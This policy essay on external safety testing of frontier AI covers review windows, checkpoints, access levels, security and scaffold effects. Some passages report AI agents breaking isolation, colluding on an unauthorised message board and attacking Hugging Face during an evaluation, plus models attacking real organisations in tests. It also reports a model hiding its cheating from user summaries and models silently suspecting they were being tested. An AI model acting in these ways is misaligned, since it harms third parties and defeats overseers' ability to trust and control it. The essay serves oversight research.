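In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Some testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. One of them said that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can speed up the marking of a question set that once took a week by hand, but it doesn't help much with finding abilities that people discover by working with a model for two months.

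An earlier draft of the American order would have allowed the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Both periods are maximums, so a developer could take part while offering only three days.

The fullest public record of a recent testing period comes from a private tester, SecureBio, which works on biological risks and tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives every date: access on 26 October, preliminary findings on 30 October, updated versions from OpenAI on 6 November, a final report on 13 November and public release on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days from first access to final report, including seven with the versions that OpenAI was preparing to launch.

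The table puts this next to what governments and news reports have disclosed about other models.

| Model | Tester | Government body? | Stated access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Some of OpenAI's testers | No | Less than a week | Financial Times |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | ENISA | Yes | From September 2026, after launch | TecnoAndroid |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | Yes | Before release | Mint |
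| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ENISA | Yes | From about a week after launch | TecnoAndroid |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AISI | Yes | None at release | Jones |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | UK AISI | Yes | Testing under way in October 2026 | The Indian Express |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | SecureBio | No | 26 October to 13 November 2026 | SecureBio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | UK AISI | Yes | Results published 1 December 2026 | AISI |

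For the government bodies, the table mostly gives the order of events but not how long access lasted. "Before release" could mean two days or two months, and a failure to find a dangerous ability means much less after two days. To judge a negative result, a reader needs at least the dates when access began, when testing stopped and when the developer last changed the model. SecureBio's report shows that a tester can publish the first two dates, and when each new version was delivered, without revealing anything dangerous.

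### What fits into a window

Reading the transcripts of a test can take longer than running it. In an illustrative case, a team runs the model five times on each of 100 tasks and allows three hours a run, which makes 1,500 run-hours. With 20 runs going at once, the testing takes 75 hours, or about three days. Reading the 500 transcripts at half an hour each then takes 250 person-hours, or more than six working days for five people who do nothing else.

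The team also needs a couple of days to connect the model to the scaffold and check that its tools work. In one week, it can do this and complete the runs, but it has no time to read the transcripts. In two weeks, it can read most of them if it starts while later runs are still going. In 30 days, it can also fix the faults that the readers find, run the tasks again and read at least some of the new transcripts.

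If the review is short, testers first drop the human uplift study, because recruiting and training volunteers can take longer than the whole review. They next drop the second round of elicitation, in which they would use what they learned from the transcripts to write better prompts and tools. With even less time, they read only a sample of the transcripts or ask another model for summaries. Even the shortest review has time for automated scoring, which can run overnight. Unfortunately, low scores need checking against the transcripts, which testers then don't have time to read in full.

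High scores need checking too. UK AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, had a misconfigured router. Help Net Security reports that this let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had to do a great deal of difficult work to win, but they started from a better position than the designers intended. Somebody had to examine the details of the test to discover this, because the score would be the same with or without the mistake.

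Three hours a run is also becoming optimistic. On Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If all 100 tasks in the example took that long, with five runs each, the schedule would look like this:

| Length of one run | Total run-hours | Days at 20 runs in parallel | Days at 100 runs in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1,500 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 15.4 hours | 7,700 | 16 | 3 |
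| 42.6 hours | 21,300 | 44 | 9 |

At 20 runs in parallel, the slowest case doesn't fit into the American window of 30 days, even if no time is spent reading the output. More machines help if the developer can supply the model at that rate, but they don't shorten any single run. A team that starts a 42-hour run with a faulty tool may not discover the fault for nearly two days.

Reading the transcripts becomes the bigger problem. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that is probably the same text processed repeatedly, but if only a tenth of it was new, one transcript would come to more than five million words, far too many to read in half an hour. Reviewers therefore have to search the transcript for key moments or have a second model do it, and either way they may miss the reason a run failed.

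Tests also take time to build. Zero Energy took five months, and UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Reviewers therefore have to start designing a test before the model arrives. A harder successor to Zero Energy that took another five months would be ready in May 2027, and reviewers have to guess now what will be difficult for models at that time. Steady funding between reviews would help with this, but a longer review window would make little difference.

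### Which version the reviewers get

The checkpoint that reviewers test may not be the one the developer releases. In the Financial Times report of 2025, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one that testers had evaluated. OpenAI answered that its test checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

If a developer trains a model further after testing, the model can gain abilities, and the test results may then understate what the released version can do. Adding a filter changes only how easily the public can use the model's abilities, not the abilities themselves.

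SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to change the model's safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent will help someone get past that screening. OpenAI supplied several versions built on the same checkpoint with different safeguards. One version had its separate biology filters switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. It refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models in the same condition had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

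If SecureBio's access had ended with its preliminary findings on 30 October, its report would have described a weakness that OpenAI later fixed, and nobody outside the company would have checked the fix. With access to only the later versions, SecureBio might never have learned how weak the model's own refusals had been. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout, but SecureBio points out that an attacker may bypass a filter and that a company may turn it off for customers it trusts.

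The checkpoint stayed the same in this case, so SecureBio could reasonably carry over what it had learned about the model's knowledge of biology. When a developer trains the model further, reviewers have to test again, but they don't need to repeat everything. In the earlier example, rerunning 20 of the 100 tasks would take 300 run-hours, or 15 hours with 20 runs in parallel, plus 50 person-hours of reading. A team could do that in the last few days before a launch, though the smaller test could easily miss a small gain in ability. Reviewers have tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview in this way, so the approach is practical, but it depends on the developer telling reviewers that the model has changed and leaving them a few days to test it.

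### Use inside the company before any review

A developer's own staff may have been working with a model for weeks before reviewers see it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on internal deployment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the second card, thezvi notes that OpenAI had been using the models internally under controls similar to those for outside customers. The second card also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model the company is deploying "externally" that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an earlier model had met the threshold but was not released.

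A model can do harm before it goes on sale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents were taking a hacking evaluation at the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, investigated and found that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

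A review that finishes the day before launch is too late to prevent an incident like this. The attack harmed another company while OpenAI was still measuring what its agents could do, and OpenAI discovered who was responsible only a week after the attack ended. A longer review would not have helped either if it had started after OpenAI's evaluation.

The American framework does little about this period, although the White House completed it weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Developers don't have to consult the government before their staff start using a model or their engineers start running it against practice targets. To cover internal use, a review would need an earlier trigger, such as the first time the developer gives a new model internet access or lets it run for hours without supervision.

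On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for people who train and evaluate advanced agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they include limiting an agent's network access to an approved list, testing the controls before relying on them, bringing in independent evaluators to check them, and having senior leaders approve the risk before a training run or evaluation starts. These precautions are sensible, and several address the kind of failures OpenAI had in July. But each developer decides whether to adopt them, and if one doesn't, outsiders might find out only after another incident.

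### The developers' objections

Developers have reasons to keep reviews short, the most obvious being that delay helps their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026, and if either had agreed to wait another month, its rival would have had a month's head start. New models also follow each other quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November, so the 90-day review in the draft order would have lasted longer than the gap between them.

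That comparison makes the delay look worse than it is, because a company can train its next model while reviewers test the current one. A fixed review period would delay every launch by the same number of days without making launches less frequent. Waiting hurts a developer when a competitor doesn't wait, which a voluntary system allows. A mandatory rule would remove most of this disadvantage among the companies it covered, but not against companies in countries without such a rule.

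Delay can also harm the public. Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The owners of that software would want such a model as soon as possible, to repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. Under the American order, the government's 30 days come before trusted partners get access, so a long review would delay the defenders too.

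Security is a more serious objection. Each additional body with access to an unreleased model creates another opportunity to steal or misuse it, and reviewers often want the version with reduced safeguards. Models can also cause harm during the tests. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests at UK AISI. Developers can therefore reasonably question how well governments contain the models they borrow. But the July attack began in a developer's own evaluation, so keeping governments out doesn't remove the danger. Reviewers can reduce the risk of theft by using the model on the developer's servers instead of holding a copy.

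Some developers may also distrust the government. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the American order's provisions on trusted partners could allow retaliation against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, barring defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued. A developer in that position might share a model more readily with a technical body that had no say over its customers.

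Earlier access would partly answer the objection about delay. If a developer hands over a checkpoint six weeks before launch, reviewers can connect their tools, run the slow tests and read the transcripts while the company finishes the product. They then need only a few days with the final version to see what has changed. The developer loses little time, but it has to show outsiders an unfinished model whose faults it may be about to fix. The AI Office has asked for expert advice on "embedded evaluations", a term used in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If that means evaluators work alongside the developer's staff, they could start even earlier, since they would not have to wait for a handover.

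Reviewers can also keep testing a model after its release. CAISI's agreements allow this, and UK AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Later testing can use better scaffolds and draw on what users have discovered. If reviewers find something dangerous in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the company can tighten the filters or withdraw the model the same day. But Head Topics reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its regular assessments, so only the developer and a few officials might learn what it finds after release.

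## What reviewers are allowed to see and change

How much reviewers learn depends on the access the developer gives them as well as the time they have. Even in thirty days, they will learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses every question about hacking. The minimum is black-box access, in which reviewers send text to the model and read its replies. The maximum is white-box access, in which they get the weights, can see everything that happens inside the model as it works, and can change it. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between.

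### Ordinary outputs and settings

Reviewers who can see only a model's ordinary outputs can still run question sets, capture-the-flag challenges and red teaming, so they don't have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the system itself and match how it would behave in practice. The same tests also work on any company's model, whatever its internal design, so reviewers can use them to compare a new model with older ones.

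UK AISI and CAISI both get this access before release when developers agree to it. A tester who gets nothing until launch has to use the public product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that its request limits may leave too few runs for a reliable score.

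The next level of access lets reviewers change the model's settings. Many models let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers. At the default setting, a model might use 2,000 tokens on a software flaw that takes 50,000 to work out. A reviewer who couldn't change the setting would wrongly conclude that the model can't find such flaws, when a customer who paid for the highest setting could use it to find them.

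Sampling settings affect how much reviewers can learn from repeating a test. A model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the developer has fixed the temperature near zero, ten runs may be almost identical, and reviewers then learn little more from ten failures than from one. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each offered some control over sampling.

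### Why a refusal looks like an inability

Suppose reviewers give a model 50 hacking tasks. The version meant for the public solves 12, fails 18 and refuses 20, for a score of 24%. The developer then supplies a version without safeguards, which attempts all 50 tasks. It solves the same 12, plus 15 of the 20 that the public version refused, for a score of 54%. The first score understated the model's ability because it counted refusals as failures.

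Even with refusals excluded, the public version solved only 12 of the 30 tasks it attempted, or 40%, well short of 54%. A model also tends to refuse the tasks that look most like real attacks, so excluding refusals tends to leave out the tasks reviewers care about most.

Flat refusals are easy to count, but other refusals are harder to recognize. An agent might work for an hour, reach the step where it has to steal a password, and write that it has run out of options. Or it might deliver an attack program with the essential line missing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through, as well as scans of some conversations that block unsafe output in real time. Either safeguard could cut off a working attack, and a scoring program would mark the incomplete answer as a failure.

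For this reason, reviewers testing a model's capabilities should first ask for a version with reduced safeguards. Without one, they can try to persuade the public version to comply, as GAO's investigators did. But that takes time in a short review, and reviewers can't tell whether any of the model's tendency to refuse remains. Most other kinds of access can't substitute for a reduced-safeguard model. For example, if a model refuses at the first step, reviewers who read its reasoning can learn why it refused but not how far it would have got.

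A developer can reduce safeguards in more than one way, and the choice affects what a score means. It can switch off the filters around the model, but the model may still refuse requests because of its training. The earlier OpenAI models that refused all of SecureBio's requests about DNA screening were tested this way, so the results did not show whether they could have done the task. The developer can instead provide a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse.

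Reviewers regularly test models with reduced safeguards. Both CAISI and UK AISI receive them, though NIST doesn't say how many evaluations CAISI ran without one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final checkpoint and what METR calls a "railfree" version.

It is useful for reviewers to have both a helpful-only model and the released version. The helpful-only model was trained differently, so its abilities may differ a little, and reviewers can check this by running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. They also need the released version to test its safeguards.

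### The full reasoning text

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may show the user only a summary of it. The raw text helps reviewers work out why a run failed. If a model's report lists no flaws in a program, the reasoning may show that the model misread the instructions, never opened the right file, or found a flaw and left it out. In the last case, a reviewer who saw only the report would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to find the flaw.

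Forkast, a trade news site, reports that in UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often left its cheating out of the summaries it wrote for users, while its reasoning described the same behaviour as cheating. UK AISI must have seen at least some of the reasoning to know this. METR had the raw reasoning for the same model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models.

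The reasoning text is useful only if the model needs to write it, because a model that could plan an attack without writing anything down would leave nothing to read. METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. It also ran experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be. Because the reasoning can mislead, a transcript that shows no sign of the model holding back doesn't prove that it did its best.

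### Output probabilities

At every step, a model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. Reviewers usually see only the token it picked. If they can also see the probabilities, they can directly measure some things they would otherwise have to estimate from repeated runs. For example, if a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3, ten runs might produce anywhere from one to five correct answers, but reviewers who see the probabilities can read the 0.3 directly.

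The gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a model would write a particular dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, testers would need:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000 attempts

Reviewers who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular instruction. They feed the instruction to the model and multiply the probabilities of the instruction's tokens, which takes a single pass. They then avoid concluding that the model never does something it does rarely.

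Testers can measure the probability that a model will produce a dangerous text only if they can write that text down in advance. A program that exploits a software flaw could take too many forms to list, and an attack on a network depends on how the network responds. Probabilities therefore help with question sets but add little to tests on a cyber range. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to probabilities could partly make up for a short review, since testers need fewer runs to reach a reliable figure.

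Developers have shown outsiders these probabilities in the past, but doing so is risky because someone can analyse them to work out details of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model further on their own examples. This can reveal abilities that the model has but doesn't display, which testers might otherwise conclude are missing. Testers who haven't been given a model with reduced safeguards can also use fine-tuning to make one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

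If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, reviewers should be able to as well, because otherwise they are testing a more restrained model than the one customers can make. The developer also has to avoid filtering out the testers' training examples. An interface that rejects training data about hacking would block the examples a hacking test needs, so Charnock and colleagues list "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

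OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface without giving them the weights, and Microsoft's Azure service has offered the same for GPT-4o. It is less clear how often government reviewers get this kind of access to an unreleased model.

### Weights and internal states

Testers with the deepest access can examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes a text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from these numbers whether the model is representing some idea, such as that it is being lied to. They can also change the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering, and see how its behaviour changes. With gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the model would affect its output, they can search for weaknesses systematically.

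Access to a model's internal states keeps reviewers from treating what it writes as a full account of what it is doing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an early example, in which Anthropic looked for signs that its model Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested. The model wrote down such a suspicion at a rate of 0.8%, while its internal states pointed to an unwritten one at a rate of 6.5%, so a tester with only the reasoning text would have missed most of the cases.

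Anthropic's own staff did that work. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes a rule that outside testers should get access equivalent to what a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the rule is sensible because a company can't easily claim that a method is pointless when its own staff rely on it.

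### Does a capability test have to look inside?

Casper and colleagues think that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so she tends to find the failures she thought to look for. Without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can guarantee that a system will never fail. She also can't study the model apart from its filters, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

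They illustrate the advantage of access to a model's internal states with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can collect its outputs and look for a pattern. If she can also see the internal states, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and this is stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers to them than any number of even-handed answers.

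This example works because political leaning is one idea that a classifier can look for. Breaking into a hospital's network requires thousands of smaller skills and the persistence to combine them. A probe might show that a model represents the concept of a buffer overflow, a common kind of software flaw, but it would show the same for a model that had only read about the concept in a textbook. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

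Much of their other evidence concerns finding inputs that make a model misbehave and explaining why it gave a certain answer. Both matter a great deal for testing safeguards and for laws that entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, but they matter less for finding out whether a model can do something. If a model takes over a practice network, testers can confirm it from the network's logs without looking inside the model.

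For capability tests, their argument is strongest on fine-tuning. They count fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box, and under that classification white-box access loses much of its advantage for measuring capability. It keeps some advantage, since Charnock and colleagues cite work on open models in which tampering with the internal states uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed entirely. Internal access may also become essential if models start to hide what they can do.

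For now, the kind of black-box access reviewers have probably affects a capability score more than whether they also get the model's weights. Black-box access can mean using a public chatbot with all its filters on, or a version with no safeguards that shows its full reasoning. If a report lists only "black-box access", readers can't tell which of these the reviewers had.

### Information as a form of access

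Reviewers also learn from what the developer tells them, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. The easiest useful thing for the developer to share is its own score. If the company's engineers got the model to solve 70% of some hacking tasks and the reviewers get 45% on the same tasks, the reviewers know something is wrong with their set-up before they spend three weeks using it. Even a yes or no helps, as when OpenAI once confirmed to METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

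The developer's scaffold saves time in a similar way. Engineers may have spent months learning which tools and instructions suit a model, and a reviewer who starts from nothing will do worse for reasons unrelated to the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But reviewers who use only the developer's scaffold inherit its blind spots, so they should also try one of their own.

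Information about training data can reveal that a test's questions were in the data. It can also suggest which subjects to test more carefully. For example, a model trained on a large collection of virology papers needs a more careful biology test than one whose developer removed them. Information about known weaknesses is useful mainly for testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, details of how the filters work, the scores the filters produced and lists of documented vulnerabilities.

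Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four types and describe three degrees of disclosure for each.

| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included, subjects of fine-tuning and safety training, the document setting out intended behaviour | Share of dual-use material, how much got past the filters, how common it is by language and medium | Full composition of the data, how staff selected it and generated synthetic data, controlled searches of the datasets |
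| Deployment | The standing instructions given to the model, its tools and permissions | Non-public tool and data connections, sampling settings | The design of the scaffold, including how it filters outside sources |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including any that conflict, and the elicitation used | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports, red-team transcripts, analyses of how well safeguards work |
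| Safeguards | A list of measures, types of incident tracked, known vulnerabilities | Design, thresholds and measured accuracy of filters and monitors | Direct access to the filters, safety training data, rules on staff access |

No frontier company was found to have given outside evaluators more than basic information about its training data. Reviewers know less about training data than about any other part of a model's history, and developers have commercial reasons to keep it that way.

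### Three access levels and the European code

The same paper defines three levels that each combine access to the model, information about it and time. It starts from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. It names three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match each one to a level.

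| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Proposed match in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning and the option to turn filters off | Mostly minimal, but more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling control, output probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus tool connections, sampling settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
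| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus full access to internal states and filters, and fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Even AL1, the lowest level, is demanding. It requires 20 business days, or four weeks, which is close to the American maximum of 30 days. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so their access fell short of AL1. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this level, since it says in one place that AL1 leaves too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, and in another that 20 business days is enough for both.

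Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the test. But choosing a level this way requires knowing the size of the jump before the review that is supposed to measure it. In practice the developer would choose, based on its own tests. It would be safer to start at AL2 and drop to AL1 if early results show that little has changed.

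Charnock and colleagues believe that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They say that they matched the levels to the code based on their own reading, that the code is open to interpretation, and that they relied on public information about current access. The European Commission hasn't adopted the levels. The scheme also doesn't treat the three components as interchangeable. Reviewers with only a few days won't have time to read a thousand pages of internal test reports, and documentation won't reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's internal states.

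*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the levels but puts raw reasoning text in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. Two reviews could therefore both report "AL1 access" even though reviewers saw the model's reasoning in only one of them. Until writers agree on the definitions, a list of what reviewers had access to is more informative than a level.

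### What developers stand to lose

The most serious risk is theft of the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and keep using it even if it is later withdrawn. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues rated the dangers of each kind of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated permission to modify the model as the riskiest, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Asking the model questions was among the least risky, though a competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a test make every kind of access more dangerous. The ratings are indicative, and the project, which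 Google supported, considered private evaluators but not government regulators. A government tester may have better security than a small non-profit, but foreign intelligence services may also try harder to break into it.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than model weights because people can remember them. A tester who learns how one company filters its training data may accidentally reveal it while working with another, and government reviewers work with most of the leading companies. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, since competitors regularly try to hire them. This is a fair point about the relative size of the risks, but it doesn't reassure a company that already worries about its employees.

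A government test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may contain classified information, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions pass through the developer's computers. The need to protect the test is a reason to bring the model to the government, although keeping it at the company may better protect the model's weights.

Secrecy also makes the results less useful. A company that learns only that its model did badly on a classified test can't check the finding or train against the problem. Reviewers could give the details to employees with security clearances, or write an unclassified task that requires the same skill. Neither option fully solves the problem. For example, a fix that works on the unclassified task may not work on the classified one.

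### Ways to give access without giving the model away

The simplest protection is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let testers work through an interface. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, and the method is enough for every level of access up to fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues would extend it to "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy it. They note that how to design such an interface is an open research problem. Some outputs that look harmless would let a tester reconstruct the weights, so the developer and tester would need someone to settle disputes over individual requests.

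In a related proposal, testers get complete access to a mock model, use it to write their analysis code, and then send the code to run on the real model. This protects the real model well, but it suits planned measurements better than exploratory work, where each step depends on the last result.

Testers can also work on site at the developer. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. On-site work has begun on a small scale in AI, where a METR researcher spent weeks working from inside Anthropic. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. They set out four levels of assurance and consider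 the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but NIST hasn't explained whether testers run a copy of the model on government machines or use a protected connection to the developer's. A copy puts the developer's weights at risk, while a connection may expose the government's test. The choice also affects the quality of the review, because if a run fails due to a fault in the software that serves the model, the engineers who could fix it may not have the clearance to see what went wrong.

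Secure enclaves might one day resolve the conflict. These sealed areas of a computer chip can run a program without revealing it to the machine's owner. In principle, the developer could supply the weights and the government could supply the test without either seeing the other's secret. Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

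| Arrangement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reduced-safeguard model | In use by CAISI, UK AISI and METR |
| Raw reasoning text | In use by METR, and evidently by UK AISI for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Developers have offered it to customers; use in government reviews unclear |
| Outside tester on the developer's premises | Tried by METR at Anthropic |
| Testing in classified environments | Supported by CAISI's agreements; few public details |
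| White-box analysis through an interface | Proposal |
| Weights and tests in a secure enclave | Proposal |
| Equal access for inside and outside testers | Proposal |

More conventional precautions, which other industries use routinely, would remove much of the risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire when a test ends, background checks on testers, logs of every session and access to only the parts of the system that a test requires.

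Testers may also have to give up some freedom to publish in exchange for access. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. Readers can take such a condition into account when the tester discloses it, but they can't tell what the company asked the tester to leave out.

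## How much the result depends on the testers' effort

Two teams with the same access to the same model can get very different scores, depending on the scaffold, which is the set of instructions, tools and software they put around the model. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two scaffolds. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

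### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of moves the model makes with the number people needed, and a model that wins in more moves than people did loses points. Like someone breaking into an unfamiliar network, the player takes a long series of actions and has to remember what the earlier ones revealed, though the games have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

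ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra with each scaffold at six settings that control how much the model reasons.

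| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When scores level off, it means only that one kind of effort is no longer raising them much. In the Standard results, going from medium to high reasoning added 16.2 points, the next step added 4.5, and the last added 3.4. A tester who had only these results would probably conclude that more effort would add little and that the model's limit was near 70%. But with the other scaffold, the model scored 96.7% on the "none" setting, and for less money.

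OpenAI had explained most of this difference in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes that its staff found by looking through the model's attempts. The scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

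OpenAI changed both settings and ran the public games again. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got beyond the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs two months later showed an even larger effect for Astra. Even with the new settings, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

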